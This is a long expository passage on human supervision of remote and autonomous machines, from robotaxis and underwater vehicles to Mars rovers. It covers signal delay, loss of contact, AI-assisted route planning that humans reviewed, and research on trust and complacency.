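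Safety is harder to judge from this experiment. Drivers reversed steering direction more often with the longer delay, a sign that they were making more small corrections. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 7.6. The researchers put most weight on heart rate, which rose with added delay, and suggest that a control station could use it to detect overload early. That result needs checking, because their table also lists longer gaps between heartbeats, which would mean a slower heart rate.

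Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Stefan Neumeier and others that compared added delays of zero, 150 and 300 milliseconds. The 150-millisecond delay did not significantly harm driving. The 300-millisecond delay clearly did, especially on a course marked with traffic cones, but people could often tolerate it in simple or slow manoeuvres. A single delay limit for remote driving would therefore be too strict for a car driving slowly around a parked van and too lenient for one in fast traffic.

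### Unsteady links and poor pictures

People can learn to allow for a steady lag. If a remotely driven car always responds half a second late, the driver can begin each turn half a second early. If the lag varies between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds, she can't time the turn, even though the average is the same. When the car doesn't respond, she can't tell whether her command is late or lost. If she waits to find out, every move takes as long as the longest delay. If she repeats the command, the car may carry it out twice.

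There is little direct evidence for this, since Trautmannsheimer and colleagues kept the delay steady within each drive. In the surgery study, participants made consistently larger errors when the researchers shuffled the delays from run to run than when they raised them step by step, even though the shuffled runs came later, when participants had more practice. This is only a hint, because the delay stayed constant within each run, whereas on a mobile network it can change partway through.

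Software can steady an uneven video link by holding back the pictures that arrive early, so that every picture appears with the same delay as the slowest one. That would be a bad tradeoff for someone steering at speed, but a good one for someone advising a car that has already stopped.

A poor picture can add to the delay because the supervisor takes longer to make out what it shows. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which heavy video compression significantly slowed people's reactions. People noticed milder compression before it had any measurable effect on them, so complaints about the picture may be a useful early warning. When the network slows, the system has to send either a sharp picture late or a blurred one on time. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues recommend treating delay and picture quality as separate settings and avoiding combinations in which both are bad.

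Intermittent pictures are more of a problem when things in the scene can move between them. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) had people move a simulated block into a hole and found that intermittent pictures did not seem to make them worse at it. That result may not hold for a scene with a cyclist, who can move between pictures when a block would not.

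### Which decisions a distant supervisor can make

The veto calculation for level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder applies to every decision a distant supervisor might make. If a command is useful only within a time W of an event, and she needs a time R to notice, understand and decide, she can be responsible for that decision only if

W > D + R

where D is the round trip. This should be the worst delay that the planner expects, because emergencies won't wait for an average one. R has to include any time the request spends in a queue.

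The table applies the rule to four kinds of decision, with invented times.

| Decision | How long it can wait | Time the supervisor needs | Round trip must be under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around a cyclist | 1.5 seconds | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
| Advise a stopped machine on its route past an obstacle | 1 minute | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Approve a plan for the next stretch of work | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
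| Set tomorrow's goals | 12 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours |

On these figures, a remote driver with the simulator's 500-to-700-millisecond loop could not be responsible for avoiding the cyclist. A supervisor on Earth could advise a stopped rover on the Moon, but not one on Mars. She could approve a Mars rover's plans when the planets are close together, but could only set its goals when they are far apart.

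A planner can also allow more time for a decision by slowing the machine down. Suppose the signal's round trip takes half a second, the driver needs a second to react and the car brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared. After a hazard appears, the car needs about 38 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour, but only about 9 from 10 miles an hour. Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour for remote driving makes sense for this reason, as does Waymo's 2 miles an hour for moving a stopped car off a fast road.

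If the supervisor can't make a decision in time, the machine has to make it. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) reached this conclusion about work on the Moon and proposed a computer-controlled machine that could make limited decisions under supervision from Earth. Such a machine reduces N in the earlier formula, because a person who gives one command for a whole sequence of actions waits only once.

McCandlish tried this by programming the simulated hand to do the three most precise parts of the job: picking up the block, finding the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. People could start each routine when they liked and switch it off if it went wrong. The routines reduced the visual demands of the job more than the time it took, and people needed more training to use them than to steer the hand themselves. People also tended to want a picture while a routine was running, to reassure themselves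 that it was doing what they had intended. A link that is too slow for steering may still be worth keeping to provide that reassurance.

### The delays that robotaxi companies reported

Senator Markey also asked the seven automated-vehicle companies how long signals took to travel between their vehicles and their remote staff. The Office of Senator Markey published these answers:

| Company | One-way latency | Approximate round trip |
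|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 200–280 ms, at worst 1,000 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 300 ms |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | 380 ms |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | At worst about 670 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure | Unknown |

Every round-trip figure except Motional's is simply the one-way figure doubled. Doubling may mislead, since Motional reports that its signals take almost four times as long to come from the vehicle as to reach it. The figures may also not be comparable, because some companies may have counted only the network delay, while others may have included the camera and the screen, which accounted for most of the delay in the Munich simulator.

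The Office of Senator Markey objects that each company seems to have set its own safety threshold, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous. That research, the Neumeier experiment, tested people who were steering. Most of these companies' staff give advice instead, and the Office acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has identified how much delay makes giving advice dangerous.

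The decision rule suggests that these differences hardly matter for a car that has stopped safely. A signal's round trip takes about a fifth of a second longer for Waymo's overseas staff than for its American staff, but people take seconds to understand a scene and answer. Delay is more worrying when a car keeps moving while it waits for advice, and most worrying in remote driving. Tesla's delay therefore matters most, but the company gave no figure for it.

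### Can old advice still mislead?

The companies say their cars' ability to refuse unsafe advice also protects against outdated advice. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the supervisor's view was out of date.

This works when the car can detect the change itself, such as a cyclist entering the gap it has been told to use. But the car may have asked whether a police officer is waving it through. The supervisor sees the officer beckon and answers yes, which is right for the picture she saw, but by then he has raised his hand to stop the traffic. The car asked for help because it couldn't read the officer's gesture, so it can't correct her answer.

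A Waymo car passed a school bus after a supervisor gave it a wrong answer. The Office of Senator Markey asks whether a slow connection had given her an outdated picture, but nobody has established that it did.

Designers can limit the harm by making advice expire. Each answer can carry the timestamp of the image it was based on, so that the car discards the answer after a few seconds or requests new advice if the scene has changed. The supervisor can also attach a condition that the car can check, such as "pass on the left if the lane is still empty".

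Old pictures can also make a supervisor reject good decisions. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of robots that cross rough ground, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the robot assesses the ground with its own sensors, while the supervisor relies on delayed and incomplete pictures. She may reject a slope that the robot could climb, or send it into a ditch that she can't see. They propose measuring how often the two agree, and having the robot flag disagreements and report how confident it is. They have not tested whether this improves results, but a flag would at least show her which decisions to check again.

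### When contact fails

A machine usually detects lost contact when messages stop arriving, so someone has to decide how long it should wait before reacting. A remotely driven car moving at 10 miles an hour travels 4.5 metres with nobody in control if it waits one second before braking. If it waits a fifth of a second, it travels less than a metre, but ordinary delays will keep stopping it. For example, if one-way latency jumps from 140 to 500 milliseconds, as May Mobility's might at worst, the car receives nothing for about a third of a second. The car could instead slow down after a short gap and stop after a longer one.

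A car that receives only advice from its remote supervisor can keep driving without contact until it needs help. Several companies told Senator Markey that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach a supervisor in time. His office objects that this assumes the car can get off the road without the advice it was waiting for. The objection is sound, because a car is most likely to ask for help when something is in its way, and the same obstacle may be blocking the kerb.

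A fallback state is also easier to enter than to leave. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues explain that once a highly automated car has aborted a trip and stopped safely, it can't continue without outside help. If the link stays down, someone has to drive out to the car.

For some machines, or at some points in a trip, stopping is the dangerous choice, and so may be the usual alternative.

| Machine | Usual fallback | When it is unsafe | Possible alternative |
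|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stop or pull over | On a level crossing or in a tunnel | Continue to the next safe place, then stop |
| Drone | Fly back to base | A storm has moved across the route home | Land at a site chosen in advance |
| Underwater vehicle | Surface | Beneath a busy shipping lane | Move to a clear area first |
| Ship | Slow down and hold position | Near rocks in a strong current | Head for open water |

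The supervisor can't instruct the machine once contact is lost, so she has to choose which alternative it will take before it sets off. The choice may differ for different parts of the trip. A drone might fly home if it loses contact in the first half and continue to its destination if it loses contact in the second. The alternative has to work without the link, so it can't depend on a route or map that the machine would have to download at the time.

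Planners can badly underestimate how often a machine will need help and be unable to call for it. Suppose it needs help 1% of the time and the link is down 1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in 10,000. But they often have the same cause. A power cut that darkens traffic lights, as in San Francisco, may also shut down phone masts. A festival crowd that blocks the streets may overload the mobile network, and a storm that pushes a ship off course may interrupt its satellite link. If the link is down for 20% of the time that the machine needs help, the two coincide once in 500, which is 20 times as often. A supplier's promise of 99% availability doesn't cover this, so the planner has to find out how the link performs in the conditions where the machine is likely to need help.

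A second link helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Two mobile networks may share a mast or a power supply, while a satellite link may keep working during a power cut but lose its signal in a tunnel. If no second link would work in a likely emergency, the planner has to assume that the machine will operate without human help, and test whether its fallback state is good enough.

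Regaining contact can also be dangerous. A supervisor may have pressed "go" several times before realising the link was down. If the network stored those commands, the car could receive them ten minutes later, when a child is standing in front of it. The machine should therefore discard anything sent before or during the break, report where it is and what it has done, and wait for a new command.

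## Supervise by plan and report when there is no live view

Some machines work for hours without being able to send a live picture to the people responsible for them. An underwater vehicle without a cable can usually send only a few words at a time. A Mars rover may finish a day's driving before its team learns how it went. Supervisors of these machines do most of their work before the machine sets off and after it reports back. In between, they often have to decide whether a lack of messages means something has gone wrong.

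### Why radio fails in seawater

Dissolved salt makes seawater conduct electricity. A radio wave drives small currents through the water, and these turn its energy into heat. In typical seawater, the wave falls to about 37% of its original strength over a distance of roughly

250 / √f metres

where f is its frequency in hertz. At 1 megahertz, in the AM radio band, that is 25 centimetres, so less than 2% of the strength remains after one metre. GPS signals have a much higher frequency and fade within centimetres, so a vehicle has to surface to get a GPS fix. Very low frequencies reach deeper but carry little data.

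Sound travels much further, at about 1,500 metres a second. A command takes two seconds to reach a vehicle 3 kilometres away, and the reply takes another two. A supervisor could work with that four-second delay if the link carried enough data. But at 1,000 bits a second, a 50-byte status message takes 0.4 seconds to send, and a one-megabyte photograph takes more than two hours.

Working links can be slower than this calculation suggests. According to DRDC (2011), Canada's defence research agency, supervisors commonly don't know the position or health of their underwater vehicle. When the vehicle does send basic data, the data are often inaccurate and tens of seconds late.

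A relay can extend the link. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes sea trials in which a surface vehicle picked up the acoustic messages and passed them on by radio. This lets the supervisor sit further away, but the underwater part of the link is as slow as before. Engineers are also looking for alternatives to sound. *Researchers tune into Arctic under-ice sounds and test through-ice communication* (Gaines, 2026) reports a test of a prototype modem that sends data magnetically through ice.

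### With a cable and without one

Fay, Roberts and Stanton divide uncrewed underwater vehicles into two main categories, remotely operated and autonomous. A remotely operated vehicle usually has a cable to a ship that carries live video up and commands down, so a pilot can steer the vehicle around a wellhead and correct each movement as she sees it. But the ship has to stay close, and the cable can snag.

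An autonomous vehicle has no cable and can range much further. It follows a plan, sends brief acoustic messages if anyone is close enough to receive them, and reports more fully by radio or satellite when it surfaces. Its supervisor needs little skill at steering, but she has to foresee problems that a pilot could handle as they came up.

### A mission from plan to recovery

Planning starts with objectives, such as an area to survey or a suspected mine to revisit. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works in Neptune, a commercial system for controlling underwater vehicles. The software calculates a track for each vehicle, and the supervisor can accept it or move an objective to another vehicle. A vehicle may leave its track when the current changes or its sensors find something new, so the supervisor has to check what the vehicle might do as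 well as the planned track.

A small error in the plan can strand a vehicle. Suppose a vehicle that moves at 1.5 metres a second has to travel 10 kilometres out and 10 back. In still water this takes 3 hours 42 minutes. With a current of half a metre a second behind it on the way out and against it on the way back, it takes 4 hours 10 minutes. If the current is twice as strong, it takes 6 hours 40 minutes. A planner who assumed the current would cancel out could send the vehicle off with too little battery to return.

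Before launch, the crew check the seals, batteries, sensors and emergency beacon, and may try a short dive beside the ship. Launching and recovering the vehicle are both dangerous. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, note that accidents at these stages have destroyed vehicles, and that some insurers have suggested owners share the risk.

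Much of this preparation can produce no data. On a research cruise in June 2022, staff of Norway's Institute of Marine Research planned 18 missions, 13 of them before they sailed. They attempted 11 launches, but only three missions collected data, and only one of those completed its plan. The cruise was also a test of new equipment on the ship, so this failure rate may not be typical. But a planner who needs three successful missions may have to prepare many more.

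Once the vehicle is under way, the supervisor waits for its status messages. Suppose one is due every ten minutes, and 20% of messages from a healthy vehicle get lost. A failed vehicle sends nothing, and before any silence there is a 1% chance that it has failed. If messages get lost independently of each other, the chance of failure rises like this:

| Messages missed in a row | Chance that the vehicle has failed |
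|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |

Messages often aren't lost independently, though. If half of the losses happen because the vehicle spends a long stretch behind an underwater ridge, three missed messages imply only a 9% chance of failure. The supervisor can't tell from the screen whether the chance is 9% or 56%, so she needs to have checked the route beforehand and marked where silence is normal.

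Silence also has many possible causes, including a flat battery, a leak, a broken modem or a fault in the ship's own receiver. In *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems*, Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014) argue that users may settle for the first explanation they think of, leaving the real cause to make the next vehicle fail in the same way. Drawing on two detailed investigations and failure records from 205 missions by underwater gliders, they propose a probability tree, which makes people list the possible causes and estimate how likely each is.

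A vehicle that does report can be almost as hard to understand. Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, write from experience at a NATO research centre that the main bottleneck in many sea trials is working out what state the vehicle is in and whether to continue, stop or change the mission. For example, a program restarts, the acoustic link weakens, and the sonar that measures speed over the seabed briefly stops detecting the bottom. Each event is manageable, but together they may mean that the vehicle can no longer determine its position. The supervisor has to work out which came first from records that arrive late and out of sync.

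She may then have to decide whether to abort. Suppose a needless abort wastes $30,000 of ship time and the vehicle is worth $1.5 million. On money alone, she should abort if doing so raises the chance of getting the vehicle back by more than two percentage points. That low threshold favors caution, but the losses from frequent aborts add up, and some aborts are avoidable. For example, a vehicle that leaves its route and rises may only be getting a GPS fix. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, warn that people who can't tell why a vehicle has changed its behavior trust it less and may interrupt missions unnecessarily.

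Recovery can take much longer than the mission. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* describes how a British team lost Autosub 3 in the Celtic Sea. The emergency beacon gave an estimated position, but the ship was running out of time and had to leave the vehicle on the seabed. Another ship fetched it a few weeks later. The team learned only then that a faulty navigation sensor had sent the vehicle the wrong way, and that it had hit the seabed and become tangled in a discarded fishing net.

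Even a mission without incident leaves a lot of work. A vehicle that takes a photograph every two seconds for 24 hours brings back 43,200 of them. A person spending one second on each would need 12 hours to look through them all.

### The loss of Autosub2

On 16 February 2005, an earlier vehicle, Autosub2, became trapped under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. It lay beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the open sea. The team knew exactly where it was from its beacon, according to the National Oceanography Centre, but they could not reach it and had to abandon it.

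A board of inquiry reported the next year that a technical failure had caused the loss of Autosub2, but it could not identify the failure without the vehicle (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). It judged a loss of power and an abort command equally likely. An abort that sends a vehicle upwards is meant to end a mission safely, and in open water it does, but under an ice shelf it can leave the vehicle pressed against the ice.

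The board also estimated where the fault had come from:

| Likely origin of the fault | Probability |
|---|---|
| Manufacture or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

Based on these figures, the vehicle probably already had the fault when it left the ship, so closer monitoring would have helped little. The board recommended particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring, and strict quality control during assembly. It accepted that the engineers had followed sound practice, but called their lack of a formal risk assessment procedure a major management weakness.

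The percentages are less exact than they look. Griffiths and Trembanis explain that the board's experts met and agreed on a single set of judgements, which can lead to groupthink. For the next vehicle, they proposed asking each expert separately to review its fault history and estimate the probability that each fault would cause a loss in coastal water, in open water, under sea ice or under an ice shelf.

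Asking about each environment matters because the same fault can be trivial in one and fatal in another. Suppose a fault occurs on one mission in ten, and leads to a loss 1% of the time in open water and 50% of the time under an ice shelf. The risk of loss per mission is then 0.1% in open water and 5% under the ice. Over 20 missions, the chance of losing the vehicle is about 2% in open water and 64% under the ice. A good record in open water is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle is ready to go under an ice shelf.

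Records from other vehicles provide some check on such guesses, but loss rates vary widely. Griffiths and Trembanis believed that none of about 150 vehicles made by Hydroid had been lost, while eight of the first ten Seagliders had. Two of the next 12 Seagliders were lost, which suggests that a team can learn a lot from early failures.

Scientists still take the risk because some data are available no other way. According to The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf*, a vehicle called Ran disappeared on its second expedition to Thwaites Glacier. Satellites can detect the ice melting and moving, but Ran had brought back close-up images of the underside of the ice.

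### Explaining the vehicle's behavior in plain language

If a supervisor can't see the vehicle, a sentence about what it is doing and why may be the best substitute. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and SeeByte, the company behind Neptune, built a chat system called MIRIAM for this purpose. It gives warnings and answers typed questions such as "What is the battery level?"

Robb and colleagues tried it on 16 of the company's staff, who already knew the standard map display. The participants followed a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with the map and the chat side by side. The experimenter paused the mission to ask eight questions about the vehicle, such as whether it had enough battery to reach the recovery point. On average, participants answered 85% correctly. They used the chat for about six of the eight answers and the map for about four, sometimes using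 both. Those who used the chat more tended to answer more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72, controlling for how much they liked to think in diagrams).

This does not establish that the chat improved their situation awareness, because nobody used the map without it. The chat also drew on a record of every event in the simulated mission, whereas a real acoustic link would leave gaps. The researchers marked "don't know" as a wrong answer, but it may be the right one for a supervisor who has heard nothing for half an hour. A chat system should show how old its information is.

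Explanations are harder to provide than facts, because the system may have to guess. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a decision tree based on the commentary of an expert, who watched recordings of missions and talked through the reasons for each behavior. The tree gives possible reasons for what a vehicle is doing and rates the confidence in each as high, medium or low. If someone asks why a vehicle is spiralling up, the system may answer that the vehicle is getting a GPS fix or moving to a safer depth.

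The researchers showed 21 specialists three recorded missions, with seven people assigned to each of three kinds of explanation: every likely reason in brief, every likely reason in detail, or only the most likely reason in detail. Those who saw all the reasons in brief rated their understanding highest, at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for all the reasons in detail and 5.0 for a single reason. In one mission, new data changed which reason was most likely, so a system that gave only one reason appeared inconsistent. The researchers recorded how well people felt they understood the vehicle, but did not test whether they were right.

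*Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, did test their knowledge. In it, 21 people watched simulated missions and answered multiple-choice questions. They got 76% right with explanations of why the vehicle was acting as it was, 70% with answers to "why not" questions, and 60% with answers to "what if" questions. The best type depended on the subject. With explanations of why, people got every question about the vehicle's decisions right, but only 47% of the questions about where things were. With "why not" answers, they got 78% of those location questions right. The researchers compared these scores with the 33% expected from guessing, but people would presumably have done better than that from the video alone.

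In the same study, people chose explanations from experts' templates 70% of the time and explanations from language models 15% of the time. But each question offered two template explanations and only one from a model, so someone choosing at random would have picked a template two-thirds of the time. The models also date from around 2023, so newer ones might do better.

Celi and colleagues see fault diagnosis as the most promising use for language models underwater. A model could put scattered alarms in order, suggest causes and recommend checks before the next dive. On board, it could pick out the information most worth sending over a slow link. They would not let current models control the vehicle, because the models can produce false information and get the order of events wrong. They propose judging the models by how much they shorten diagnosis, but report no trial.

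A plausible explanation can also be wrong. The system that Gavriilidis and Munafo's group proposed in 2022 would run on shore and infer the vehicle's reasons from the data it receives. If those data leave out the real cause, the system may give the supervisor a fluent explanation that names a different one. Having the vehicle send its own reason would be safer, and it needn't use much of the link's capacity, since a single byte can select one of 256 prepared messages, such as "surfacing for a GPS fix".

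Evidence on workload and trust in this job is limited. Fay and colleagues point to aviation, where researchers have linked accidents with unmanned aircraft to high mental demand and poor situation awareness, and suggest that underwater work could have the same problems. In a larger experiment, *Trust, Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in Multi-AUV Control*, 95 people monitored several simulated vehicles for 30 minutes while sorting underwater pictures. The researchers also had them correct the vehicles' navigation errors to keep their attention on the map, but this did not improve their situation awareness. Making people watch a display is therefore unlikely to make up for a lack of information, though alert tones did help participants respond faster in noisy surroundings.

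Participants' trust in the vehicles stayed stable despite the errors, but DRDC described trust at sea as commonly low. One possible reason is that people in the simulator could see and fix each error, while a supervisor at sea may not learn of one until the vehicle comes back.

### A day's work on Mars

A Mars rover's team works in a similar way, with a more regular rhythm. The delay rules out steering, but it is not the only reason why the team plans a day at a time. Most of the rover's data come back through spacecraft orbiting Mars, which pass overhead only at certain times. A typical day runs as follows:

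1. Downlink: towards the end of its working day, the rover sends pictures and measurements to an orbiter, which relays them to Earth.
2. Assessment: engineers check the rover's health, find out where it stopped and compare what it did with what they had asked for.
3. Planning: scientists choose what to study next, and the supervisors (called rover planners or drivers) work out the route and the arm movements, within limits on power, time and data.
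4. Checking: the team runs the commands through a simulation and reviews them.
5. Uplink: antennas on Earth send the commands, usually in time for the next Martian morning.

If the pictures from a drive arrive late, the team may not know exactly what is in front of the rover. They then can't safely tell it to touch a rock, so they may give it work that doesn't depend on its position, such as photographing the sky. When a report is missing, the team loses some of the next day's science, but the rover can usually sit still without harm. By contrast, an underwater vehicle that waits for help may drift or run out of power.

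The length of the Martian day also adds work. It is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so a team that follows the rover's schedule starts 40 minutes later each day. After 18 days, its morning shift has become a night shift. A team that keeps office hours has to plan two or more Martian days at once whenever the schedules don't match, and the later plans can't depend on the results of the earlier ones.

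### What changed when the rover could steer itself

Without automatic steering, planners have to choose a path around every dangerous rock, so a rover can drive only as far as they can see the ground clearly. Perseverance, the rover that landed in 2021, has a system called AutoNav that steers around obstacles. Its planners can set waypoints, the points where the rover starts a new set of instructions, and let the rover steer between them. According to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), an announcement from JPL, the laboratory that runs the mission, waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart.

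A drive on 10 December 2025 shows how much waiting supervising by plan avoids. The rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, when a signal took about 20 minutes to reach it. Checking the result after every 10 metres would have required 24 round-trip waits, adding about 16 hours even with a permanent link.

With AutoNav, planners no longer need to trace every turn, but they do have to avoid leading the rover into an area it can't handle. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that AutoNav sees only from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead. It might steer around each rock and still end up in a dead end. After a drive, the team has to find out which way the rover went, since it may not have followed the line they drew. For the drive on 10 December, JPL combined the rover's pictures and data into a three-dimensional reconstruction, with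 a frame for every 10 centimetres the rover travelled. An animation also showed the paths AutoNav had considered.

### The drives that an AI model planned

That drive and a 210-metre drive two days earlier were the first on another planet to follow a route planned by AI. JPL's engineers used Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, to set the waypoints. They first had to give it data and experience from years of driving the rover.

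Claude studied orbital images and slope data and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, revised its draft and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. This planning took place on Earth before the drive and is separate from the work of AutoNav, which steers the rover around nearby obstacles.

The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover that they also use for ordinary drives. It tracked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands suited the rover's software, predict the rover's position and look for hazards. The drivers also reviewed the route themselves. They had pictures from the ground that Claude had not seen, which showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided the route more finely there. Anthropic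 describes the changes as minor.

JPL's announcement says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". That describes the draft better than the commands sent to Mars, because the drivers changed the draft first. Their correction also shows the value of checking a plan against different information. A simulator that uses the same terrain data as the planner can miss the same patch of sand, and sand can end a mission. Spirit, an earlier rover, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

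Both drives succeeded, but two drives are too few to estimate how often such a plan would fail. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that the engineers expect using it this way to halve route-planning time, but that forecast doesn't include the time spent on checks.

In a hypothetical case, a route takes four hours to plan and two to check. If a model halves the planning time, the total falls from six hours to four. If reviewers need an extra hour because they didn't draw the route themselves, the total is five. If they also reject one draft in four and spend four hours planning it again by hand, the average returns to six. The time saved therefore depends on how quickly the model can draw a route and how quickly people can spot a bad one.

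### When planning replaces watching, and when it adds to it

An hour of planning can replace many hours of watching if the machine has a long, predictable job. Repeat jobs, such as the monthly pipeline survey, save the most time and let the supervisor compare new data with old. Supervision takes even less work if software does the routine checks and the vehicle can wait safely when something goes wrong.

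A vehicle's autonomy saves its team much less work in new places. A rover rarely drives the same ground twice, so its team has to study fresh terrain for each drive. Before an underwater vehicle's first trip beneath an ice shelf, the team may spend weeks preparing for a single day's mission. This may still be the best use of their time, since nobody can go there instead.

The human effort in an operation includes the people on standby. If a ship has to stay near an underwater vehicle for 20 hours in case it needs rescuing, the crew are at work for those 20 hours even if the supervisor is asleep. They may be able to do other useful work, as the Norwegian team did when it tested the ship's instruments while waiting for solutions and approvals. A vehicle that can set out from shore and return by itself would not need a ship on standby.

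Moving the supervisor ashore doesn't remove this work either. Carsten Haagensen, an executive at the marine survey company Ocean Infinity, has a commercial interest in uncrewed vessels but describes running them as more demanding in many ways. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026), he says that teams must plan recovery in advance because they can't always reach the machine, and must rely on combined data where a crew could look for themselves. A control centre watches his company's vessels, but when a vehicle is going to be out of contact, the team has to decide before launch who will search for it, with which ship, and after how many hours of silence.

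## Match trust to what the machine can do

When a vehicle is out of contact, its team has to rely on it without being able to monitor it. Even a supervisor with a good link has time to check only some of a machine's work. She will miss failures if she trusts the machine too much, and she will waste time on unnecessary checks if she trusts it too little.

Many studies of this problem use the definitions in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and machines. Trust is the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is what she does, such as leaving an autopilot on. The two often go together, but a supervisor may trust a route planner and still draw the route herself because setting up the software takes longer. People with a heavy workload have also used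 automation they trusted little, according to research cited in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022). So if a log shows that a supervisor accepted 95% of a machine's plans, she may have done so only because she was busy.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust beyond the machine's ability. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automatic navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is the opposite error. In some paper mills, workers rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. In remote work, undertrust can also lead an operator to call a vehicle home when nothing is wrong with it.

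### Why one level of trust is not enough

A survey vehicle might find 99% of the damage on a pipeline in clear water but only 60% in murky water. If nine dives in ten were in clear water, it would find about 95% on average. A supervisor who expected 95% on every dive would trust it slightly too little in clear water, which hardly matters, and far too much in murky water, where she should check the pictures herself.

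Lee and See name three qualities that her trust lacks. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes, and hers doesn't change at all. Functional specificity means trusting each function separately, since a vehicle that follows a pipe perfectly may still be bad at recognising cracks. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as conditions change, for example when a storm stirs up the seabed halfway through a dive.

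Much research misses these distinctions because it measures trust with a single overall rating. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which deals with AI systems that explain their outputs, argues for helping people recognise when a system is reliable and when it isn't, and act accordingly. Raising or lowering their average trust doesn't help them do this. For the survey vehicle, a note to check the pictures if visibility is under two metres would be more useful than a campaign to build confidence in it.

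### Where the idea of complacency comes from

In this research, complacency means checking a machine too little because it seems to be working, as when a supervisor never opens the vehicle's pictures. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. For example, a supervisor might see what looks like a crack in the pictures but still accept the vehicle's report of "no damage".

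*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some, and the participants had to notice those themselves. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

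After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability was constant or varied.

The second result separates complacency from the vigilance decrement. These people could watch the instruments well enough for half an hour, but stopped when they had other work and the automation seemed predictable. A remote supervisor who answers emails while a vehicle runs is in a similar position. In the first result, the constant group included people with poor automation, so predictability may have mattered as much as high reliability. Designers shouldn't respond by making good machines erratic, a remedy Bainbridge warned against.

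A trusting attitude does not necessarily lead to careless checking. Lee and See report a 1993 study in which people took a questionnaire meant to measure their tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, those who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. An employer who screened out trusting applicants might therefore reject the better supervisors. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they say this needs more research.

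### When skipping a check makes sense

Critics of the idea of complacency point out that nobody can check everything, so missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. According to SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, some argue that a person is complacent only if she checks less often than is optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to define.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to define the best pattern of checking for a flight simulation with several tasks, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When the model was applied to earlier data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The model doesn't support checking good automation less, because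 the best pattern in that simulation was the same however reliable the automation was.

For a job with a clear price, the sum is simpler. If a machine fails in a proportion p of its runs, a failure costs L minutes, and a check takes c minutes and catches a proportion d of failures, then checking pays when

p × d × L > c

If a failure wastes 500 minutes and a 5-minute check catches 80% of failures, checking saves time on average only when the machine fails in more than 1.25% of its runs. At a 2% failure rate, each check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 minutes, for a net gain of 3 minutes. At 1%, each check saves only 4 minutes, so the operator loses an average of one minute per check.

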